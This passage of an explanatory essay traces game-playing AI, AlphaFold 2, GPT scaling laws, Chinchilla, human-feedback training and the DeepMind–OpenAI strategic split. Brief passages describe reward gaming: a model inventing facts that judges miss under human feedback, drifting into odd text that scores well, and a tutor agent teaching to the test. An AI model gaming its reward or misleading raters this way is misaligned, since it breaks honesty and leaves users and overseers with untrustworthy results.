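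Fast, inexpensive repetition matters because a system learns little from each game of self-play. A robot that took one minute per attempt would need more than nine years to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games that AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Running many robots at once would reduce the time but not the cost or the breakages. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment lasting months, this kind of training would not be feasible.

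The network also needs an output for every possible move. Go has 362, including passing. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672, enough to describe every way a piece could move from every square, and its shogi network has 11,259. A task such as improving a company's sales has no fixed list of moves. Writing has one if each token counts as a move, but the number of possible sequences is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, more than the number of move sequences in Go. There is also usually no rule for deciding whether a text counts as a win.

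All of these games also let the player see everything that matters. In poker the other players' cards are hidden, so the exact position is unknown when the search starts. The MuZero paper does not directly address such games, and the programs that beat professionals at poker used different methods.

Some practical tasks, such as video compression, meet the conditions. A computer can compress the same clip repeatedly, choose from a limited range of settings, and measure the size and quality of the result. Sarah Dean reports that MuZero's approach improved the control of video compression at YouTube by about 4%.

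### AlphaFold 2 and the other "Alpha" systems

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a major test in 2020, is also a specialised system but learns differently. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Simulating the physics is too slow even for proteins of moderate size, so the system had no fast simulator to practise on. But it could learn from the structures of about 100,000 different proteins that researchers had already worked out.

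In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained the network on these structures by supervised learning. The input is the protein's sequence of amino acids and similar sequences from related proteins. The related sequences contain clues about the shape because, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other, even when they are far apart in the chain.

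The first part of the network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of amino acids in the protein, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also compares pairs in groups of three, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. The second part places the amino acids in space. It starts with all of them at the same point, then moves and rotates each one. The network feeds its output back in as input several times to refine the structure. During training, the loss measures how far the predicted atom positions are from the real ones.

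AlphaFold 2 produced some of its own training data. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions with high confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and experimental structures, which made it considerably more accurate. This resembles self-play, but there were no game rules to determine whether a prediction was correct, so the experimental structures remained the only independent source of correct answers.

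In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, the fourteenth round of a competition held every two years. Entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have recently found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

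*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives a higher figure, about 1.5 ångströms over 96 targets. The two figures are compatible because the 0.96 is a median that leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each backbone. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the competition. Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives among its training examples.

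Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 has no opponent, reward or tree search. Its name and maker have nonetheless encouraged the belief that it grew out of AlphaGo. The two projects did share people, including Hassabis and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. An article on the history of protein prediction is even titled *Starting at Go*, although it credits AlphaFold's result to comparisons of related sequences, known structures and machine learning.

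Sarah Dean counts several other "Alpha" systems as specialised versions of AlphaGo's method: AlphaTensor (faster matrix multiplication), AlphaDev (sorting routines), AlphaProof (olympiad mathematics) and AlphaChip (chip layouts). MuZero also seems to her to descend from AlphaGo's method, though its name lacks "Alpha", while AlphaFold, AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve do not.

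## How a language model becomes versatile

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing games whose winner a program could compute. An essay has no equivalent result, so a language model cannot learn to write in the same way. It first learns to predict the next token in text that people have already written. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples or build a simulator.

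### Predicting the next token

A GPT model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for the prediction. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. To write, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

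During training, the loss for each token is

loss = −log p(next token)

where p(next token) is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.61. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over billions of tokens.

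The average loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can fully predict text. After "The coin landed on", people might write "heads" and "tails" equally often. The network does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. If it gave "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1, the average would rise to 1.20. The network therefore minimises its loss by matching its probabilities to how often people write each continuation. If most texts repeat a misconception, the network lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

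### Why one objective teaches many skills

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain how a model can learn tasks it was not explicitly trained to do by predicting text. A system for one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each output given an input, while a general system also has to take the task into account and estimate p(output | input, task). Ordinary language can express the task, input and output as one string, such as the words "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation, so predicting the end of that string is the same as translating the sentence.

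The web contains many strings that include a translation, though nobody wrote them as training examples. Radford and colleagues found one in which a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A network that has learned some French gives "parfum" a higher probability than one that hasn't, so its loss on that string is lower.

Arithmetic and chess work in the same way. A network that can add will predict the token after "48 plus 76 is" better than one that cannot. Chess players record games as lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and a network that keeps track of the pieces can rule out most continuations. But the network is trained to predict the move that somebody played, even if a better one was available, as in the first stage of AlphaGo's training.

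A network could also lower its loss by memorising, but *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, argues that this works only up to a point. A network memorises sums first because it can probably store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general method of addition would take. Text from the whole internet contains too many sums to store, so the general method eventually predicts better. The essay's sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, suggests that networks learn to reason later than they learn facts because facts help to predict many tokens, while correct reasoning only occasionally changes the prediction. On this account, training may give little weight to a skill that people value highly.

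### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. It still needed separate fine-tuning for each task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested it on 12 sets of language problems, and it set new records on nine. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story from two options, it scored 86.5%, up from 77.6% for the best earlier system. When they trained the same network directly on the tasks, without the books, its average score on eight of them fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

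OpenAI's researchers also tried their first GPT model without fine-tuning. To find out whether a piece of text was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Results from tricks like this improved steadily as the model processed more text from books, even though it was trained only to predict the next word.

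Radford, Wu and colleagues described the systems of the time as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", and they mainly tested how well GPT-2 could perform tasks without any fine-tuning. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. On a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version at first, because it feared misuse.

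GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its main advance was in few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt. For instance:

p!l.a/n e t = planet

g/a.r d!e.n = garden

w.i!n/t e.r =

The most likely continuation is "winter". The examples only change the text that the model is continuing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a test with 10,000 words disguised in this way. GPT-3 recovered 8% of them from an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after 100. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so the model probably worked out the task from the prompt, although OpenAI could not rule out similar puzzles in the training data.

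In other cases, the examples may only show which familiar task the user wants. In the LAMBADA test, the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2's wrong answers were mostly sensible continuations that did not end the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, above the previous record of 68.0%, and 86.4% with a few fill-in-the-blank examples showing that one final word was needed.

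GPT-3 also did well on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scoring 71.2% when given examples but no access to documents. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. However, GPT-3's scores varied widely between similar tasks. On Natural Questions, which asks for more detailed facts from Wikipedia, it scored 29.9%, while the same fine-tuned system scored 44.5%.

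GPT-3's arithmetic results suggest that it did more than recall memorised answers. OpenAI tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, so memorised sums cannot explain most of the correct answers. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that GPT-3 was trying to calculate. But a fully general method would work just as well on five digits, so GPT-3 had learned at best an unreliable version of addition.

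*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. This is only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which could play nothing but Go.

### How large to make the model

Before GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers had measured how a language model's loss depends on its size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, with enough data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 across networks of very different sizes.

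"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of a larger computing budget into a larger model. With 100 times as much computation, the best model would be about 29 times as large but train on only about 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but trained on about the same number of tokens.

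DeepMind then revised the rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The estimate was 1.69.
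- A and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size. The estimates were 406.4 and 0.34.
- B and β set how much loss comes from limited training data. The estimates were 410.7 and 0.28.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss formula predicts a total loss of 1.99 for Gopher, of which 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited training data. More text could therefore have reduced its loss far more than more parameters could.

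Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, both should be about 10 times larger. Their results imply roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, far more than developers were using.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
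| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the new rule, using about as much computation to train it as Gopher. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, slightly better than Gopher's 1.99. That small difference came with a clear gain in skill. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, which included college mathematics and formal logic. It also needed about a quarter of the computation Gopher did to write each token.

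The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better procedure for adjusting its parameters, which lowered the loss by itself in smaller tests. DeepMind also had only these two large models to compare. But a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. For a budget of 10^21 operations, the OpenAI rule gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and the DeepMind rule about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

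"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced much of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate gradually, and a model does best if it reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it would be trained on. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore higher than they would have been in a shorter run with a schedule to match, which made extra data look less valuable than extra parameters. Many of their models were also very small, and trends among small models did not carry over exactly to large ones.

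In 2025 and 2026 the Chinchilla rule was still a useful reference point, but developers often departed from it on purpose. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users pays for every token the model writes, so it may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer.

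According to the formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 14.5 trillion tokens, or 1,450 per parameter. It would need about one and a half times as much computation as Chinchilla to train, but only a seventh as much to generate each token. These figures are rough because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the experiments it was based on.

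The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted in 2022 that dense models would stop growing and that PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, would remain about the largest. Many leading models now use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, a single value of N can't describe both how much the model can store and how much compute it needs to run.

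No version of the law predicts when a particular skill will appear. As the GPT-3 models grew larger, their average loss fell smoothly, but their arithmetic improved suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter version solved about half of the two-digit additions in the test and less than 10% of the problems in most harder categories, while the full model solved every two-digit addition.

### Training from human feedback

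A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. If a user types a question, the model may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Few-shot prompting helps, but most people do not want to write examples before they ask for something. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. A later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes ChatGPT as a "somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient web interface.

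The further training uses a reward model, as ChatGPT's did, and has three stages:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to each request, and the reward model learns from their rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers and trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

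The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. If it gives scores of rA and rB to answers A and B, the formula for how likely people are to prefer A is

p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.73. The loss is again −log p, which is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has ranked.

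In the third stage, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's probabilities move too far from those it had before. Without the penalty, the model might start producing strange text that happens to score well.

This objective rewards correct answers only to the extent that people recognise and prefer them. Suppose one answer gives the wrong date for a treaty in a clear, confident paragraph, and another gives the right date but reads badly. A judge who checks the date will probably choose the correct answer, but one who doesn't may choose the wrong one, and the reward model is then trained on that mistaken choice. Even if the judges made no mistakes, the reward model would still make some, because it has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons.

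In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins, however confident the other player's style. Human feedback applies to a much wider range of tasks and can reward qualities that no rule can score, such as tone and helpfulness, but it is less exact. It does little to stop a model from inventing facts when a judge would not notice. Developers have since added reinforcement learning that directly rewards correct results on problems where a program can check the answer, such as those in mathematics and programming.

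## Why DeepMind backed games and OpenAI backed language

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build general AI but took different approaches. Neither presented its strategy as a formal argument, but their publications and their leaders' recollections contain enough to reconstruct one for each.

### DeepMind's argument

The case for games runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to act well in an environment, which means choosing actions that achieve goals there.
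2. Games are cheap environments with a clear score, so researchers can develop and test learning methods on them quickly.
3. Methods that master games will carry over to science and other real problems.

If all this is true, a laboratory should build stronger and stronger game players, then apply the same methods to harder environments.

DeepMind's founders held this view of intelligence from the start. Mallaby quotes their business plan, which listed "language is intelligence expressed" among the field's mistaken but influential hypotheses. Hassabis saw language as a system of symbols that could not teach a machine about the world by itself. He gave Mallaby the example of a 1990s AI system that had the sentence "A dog has legs" in its database but could not match the word "legs" to the pixels in a picture of a dog. This is known as the grounding problem. Hassabis thought a machine would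 have to solve it by acting, either with a robot body or in a simulated world.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) later gave the fullest statement of the view. It proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. For instance, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals that might steal them.

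On this account, the choice of reward hardly matters. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To maximise its total, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and set up a company. Their main real example was AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward that arrived only at the end of each game. Researchers had long studied these as separate problems.

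TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that its supporters repeated it instead of providing evidence. This is partly fair. For almost any animal ability, somebody can think of a reward it would help to maximise, so it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

Silver and colleagues also made a more testable claim, that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire these abilities in practice. But they gave no guarantee of how much experience this would take, which matters to a company with a limited budget. An agent that starts by picking up pebbles at random might not discover in any practical amount of time that founding a company would help it collect more.

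A published response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes the use of a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that several goals can be weighted and combined into one number. But somebody still has to choose the weights, for example by deciding how much extra risk a delivery robot should accept to arrive a minute sooner. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where winning is the only goal.

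Games are convenient because they have a clear score, which most problems lack. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, later conceded this with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and his co-author on "Reward is enough". *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) states that game-playing agents had not moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

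DeepMind's game-playing methods have a mixed record in science. AlphaFold 2 did not use AlphaGo's method, so the work on games gave the project people and confidence more than an algorithm. AlphaProof is better evidence that the methods carry over. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. A program checked its proofs, giving it a score as exact as the result of a Go game. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These cases suggest that the methods carry over to sciences with an exact checker or a good simulator, which many sciences lack.

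### OpenAI's argument

The case for language is shorter:

1. A network's performance improves predictably as developers scale it up.
2. Text contains examples of most of the tasks that people do.
3. Training one large network on text is therefore the shortest route to a general system.

In its early years, OpenAI worked on games and robots as well as language. It developed this argument only around the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when the scaling laws quantified the first claim.

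Those laws did not predict particular skills, however, so OpenAI had to gamble that reducing the loss on text from the whole internet would produce them. Jonathan Godwin, a former DeepMind employee, writes in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that it was far from clear in 2019 that this would lead to the abilities later seen in large language models.

The supply of text is another limit on scaling. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that developers had already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon would. They may have been right about the limits of human text, but language models first trained on it have improved quickly since then, partly because reinforcement learning on checkable problems produces new training data, much as self-play does.

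"Reward is enough" gives several reasons to doubt that text covers most human tasks:

- People often use language together with sight, touch and gesture, as when two people carry an awkward object through a doorway.
- They use it to bring about results. A salesperson learns which words sell more, which requires trying them on customers.
- Future events, such as a new disease, may call for language that no existing text contains.

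Silver and colleagues also argued that a fixed set of data is enough only for problems that the data already largely solves. They wrote that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

The squirrel example understates what a model can learn from fixed data, because human text also covers engines, farming and mechanical design, and a model can combine them. Language models' proofs of open conjectures in 2026 are stronger evidence of this, since nobody had written down a solution to copy. But today's leading models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so their results don't show that text alone would have been enough.

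Even if scaling works and text covers most tasks, another route to generality could be shorter, though none has been so far. Silver and Sutton accept that training on human data produced a much wider range of abilities than training in simulators did, but they think a system that mainly imitates people is unlikely to surpass them in many important fields.

### What Hassabis says he misjudged

Hassabis gave Mallaby his own explanation of why he was slow to see the importance of language models. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) dates the start of their conversations to just as ChatGPT set off the AI boom, so Hassabis already knew the result of his mistake when he explained it.

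He had underestimated how much language can teach about the physical world. He used to think that a person who had read all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or how heavy it would feel to pick up. He now thinks language is "more inherently grounded" than he had assumed. The people who rate a language model's answers have lived in the world, so the model learns from their experience indirectly.

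Human ratings cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-3 could do a wide range of tasks before OpenAI trained it on feedback. But the same reasoning applies to the text GPT-3 learned from, because some of the people who wrote it had also dropped glasses and written about it.

Hassabis had also overestimated the variety of human life. He said that five or ten years earlier he might have guessed that possible human behaviours amounted to something like 10^50 bits of information. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around 10^13, because the internet holds about 14 trillion words and these seem to cover nearly everything people do.

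This estimate is very loose, because a word is not an experience and a model that generalises can deal with situations nobody has described. But his main point does not depend on the figure. He calls language models "unreasonably effective" because he had expected a system trained on the whole internet to be far from understanding human civilisation, and it was not.

Hassabis still has doubts about models trained only on text and code. In June 2026 Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, asked him whether models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which writes software well and might soon be able to improve itself, were the path to AGI. Hassabis replied that DeepMind had always worked on several approaches at once, including scaling and coding, but that a complete AGI would also have to understand the physical world. He gave robots and smart-glasses assistants as examples of products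 that need this.

The introduction to the interview in 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) presents his view as a claim that text and code alone cannot lead to AGI. His own answer is milder. He says a model trained on text and code might do most office work and mathematics but still fall short of a "complete" AGI. This doubt is much narrower than the one in DeepMind's business plan.

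### Culture, staff and money

Other explanations focus on how the two laboratories worked. Godwin wrote his essay after the release of ChatGPT, and Mallaby published his biography in 2026, so both already knew the outcome they were explaining, though Mallaby interviewed people on several sides, including Sutskever and DeepMind's estranged co-founder Suleyman. The writer Gwern Branwen, known for *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gave his explanation in 2020. GPT-3 had appeared by then, but ChatGPT was more than two years away and many researchers still dismissed scaling.

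Godwin starts with the choice of targets. A laboratory whose Go program beats the world's best players, or whose protein program wins a competition, can say it has solved the problem and publish the result in a leading journal. GPT-3 had no such target. Nobody knew in advance how much training it would need to count as a success, and question-answering benchmarks did not capture what made it so striking to use. Godwin thinks a laboratory that measured its success mainly by papers in elite journals was unlikely to spend heavily on such a project.

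DeepMind's preference for clear targets was common in the field. Koch and Peterson trace this preference to the late 1980s in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), when AI research had disappointed its funders and the US government began to push for measurable progress on set tasks. They argue that benchmarks made progress easier to see but discouraged researchers from exploring ideas that did not improve the scores, and that the field came to concentrate on ever larger networks.

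This complicates Godwin's contrast, because it suggests that a culture of measurement can also lead to scaling. OpenAI could also measure GPT-3's loss precisely, and it tested the model on many benchmarks. It lacked only a score at which everybody would agree that it had solved language.

The two companies also differed in whom they valued. Godwin notes that comparatively few of GPT-3's authors came from elite academic machine learning, where reviewers often reject engineering work as lacking novelty. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography quotes a passage saying that Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. The reviewer adds that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

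Gwern gives more weight to money. DeepMind had Google's long-term funding and far more staff, so it could make steady progress without risking the company on one idea. OpenAI had fewer resources and could not hope to win by copying DeepMind, so it bet heavily on scaling, which its rivals did not take seriously.

Godwin points out that both laboratories had large technology companies behind them, but he agrees that OpenAI needed to prove itself in 2019, when many people thought it lacked a clear focus. The two accounts are compatible, because Microsoft's first $1 billion arrived only that year and OpenAI needed impressive results to attract more.

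DeepMind had once faced similar pressure. According to the LessWrong review, its early investor Peter Thiel had given up on investing more by late 2012, partly because of the cost. Hassabis disliked raising money and was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but Google credibly promised enough computing power. The 2014 sale meant DeepMind no longer had to keep persuading investors, which OpenAI still had to do five years later.

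Gwern also believed that DeepMind, and Hassabis in particular, expected to reproduce the human brain one module at a time and then assemble the parts. This was an outsider's inference, and it fits poorly with "Reward is enough", in which four DeepMind researchers argued that a single objective could produce every ability together. There were probably people at DeepMind who held each view. The company also changed course quickly, publishing its language model Gopher less than two years after GPT-3 and almost a year before ChatGPT.

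The organisational explanations are therefore more convincing about why OpenAI moved first, and why it turned its models into products sooner, than about why DeepMind had doubted language. The founding business plan is better evidence about those doubts, because DeepMind's founders wrote it before anybody knew how language models would turn out.

### OpenAI's own game player

OpenAI's work from 2018 and 2019 also does not fit the division between a games laboratory and a language laboratory. While some of its researchers were building GPT-2, others were using self-play, DeepMind's favourite method, to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the project.

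In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. Every player controls a hero with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions for each hero in that time. A whole game of Go takes about 150 moves. OpenAI Five typically chose from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions each time. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere.

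OpenAI simplified the game somewhat. Its system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches excluded items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment. The system also received the game's data directly instead of from the screen image, so it had access to everything visible to its team at once, whereas a person has to click around the map.

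The network had about 159 million parameters and could carry information forward from earlier in the game. Five copies of it controlled the five heroes. It used no tree search. It learned by playing its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. The team added reward signals for events other than winning, such as collecting resources and characters dying, and these turned out to be important for successful training.

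OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, roughly a fifth of GPT-3's total. The game and OpenAI's code kept changing during that time. To avoid restarting training after every change, the team transferred the existing parameters into a modified network. They called this procedure surgery and performed it more than 20 times.

OpenAI later tested the drawbacks of this approach by training a new network from scratch on the final version of the whole setup. The new network needed only about 150 petaflop/s-days of training and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Surgery had saved a great deal of time while the project was changing, but the older network had stopped improving at a lower level than the new one reached.

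On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the figure is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it. OpenAI Five was therefore superhuman on average at its restricted version of Dota 2.

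Berner and colleagues concluded that the key was to give existing reinforcement learning methods far more computation, through longer training and larger batches (the amount of game data behind each adjustment of the parameters). The returns were less than proportional. In smaller experiments, a batch eight times larger made early training only about 2.5 times faster. They still expected scaling to become more important as tasks grew harder, and predicted that their methods would work for any two-team contest that a computer could simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

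OpenAI's confidence in scale came partly from a game, Dota 2. Sutskever and Brockman co-wrote the Dota 2 paper, which thanks Alec Radford, who led the early GPT work, and Sam McCandlish, who worked on the scaling laws, for technical discussions. Meanwhile, DeepMind was training AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II, partly with statistics from human games, and relied more on human data than OpenAI did for Dota 2.

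OpenAI Five also shows why scale alone did not lead to generality. Ten months of training produced a network that could play 17 heroes in one game, and its developers expected the method to extend only to other contests that a computer could simulate. Text, by contrast, already contained thousands of different tasks that OpenAI could train on at scale.

### The renewed case for learning from experience

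"Welcome to the Era of Experience" tries to combine the strengths of both strategies. Silver and Sutton describe an era of simulation, which produced AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, followed by an era of human data, which produced language models. The change made agents more general, but Silver and Sutton think agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, which AlphaZero had shown by finding new strategies in chess and Go. In the coming era of experience, agents would learn continuously over months or years by acting in the world.

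Silver and Sutton's main proposal is to train AI with grounded rewards, which are measurements of what happened as a result of its actions. When people rate an AI's answer, they usually judge it before anyone has seen its consequences, so they may fail to recognise a good idea and reject it. With grounded rewards, a health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still supply such a reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe in advance.

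A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time. Silver and Sutton have moved partly away from the pebble collector, which pursues one fixed signal. They accept that such a signal does not seem to suit a general system that people need to steer towards many goals.

Grounded rewards also have problems. A tutor could raise exam results by teaching to the test without improving anyone's Spanish, and the user's feedback would help only if the user noticed. Many results also take far longer to arrive than the result of a Go game. A new exercise plan, for example, may need months to show an effect. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a learned model of the world, but the agents would then depend on the model's accuracy. This may already have limited MuZero in Atari games, and a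 person's health is far harder to model than an Atari game.

Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, neither training in a simulator nor training on a fixed collection of text is enough.

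Silver left DeepMind to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes the move as a bet that language models alone will not reach superintelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, in Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first major funding). A UK government fund also invested. According to Sovereign AI (2026), the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves.

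Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that would learn everything from its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries, without pre-training. They work for Sequoia, one of Ineffable's main investors, so they have an interest in making the system sound ambitious. If the description is accurate, Silver's plan goes further than his paper with Sutton. AlphaProof, the paper's leading example, started from human proofs, and even AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go to learn from.

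*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable chose Google Cloud in June 2026 to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September, Ineffable had hired six people with the title of co-founder. Four were former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, and three of those had worked on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn sees his appointment as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research.

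Outsiders may wait some time for evidence that the approach works. FutureSearch put the median date for Ineffable's first public result, paper or demonstration at February 2028, with an 80% chance that it would come between February 2027 and June 2030. It gave a 33% chance that the first headline result would be in games or simulated environments, more than for any other field.

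## Superhuman on average, beatable in the worst case

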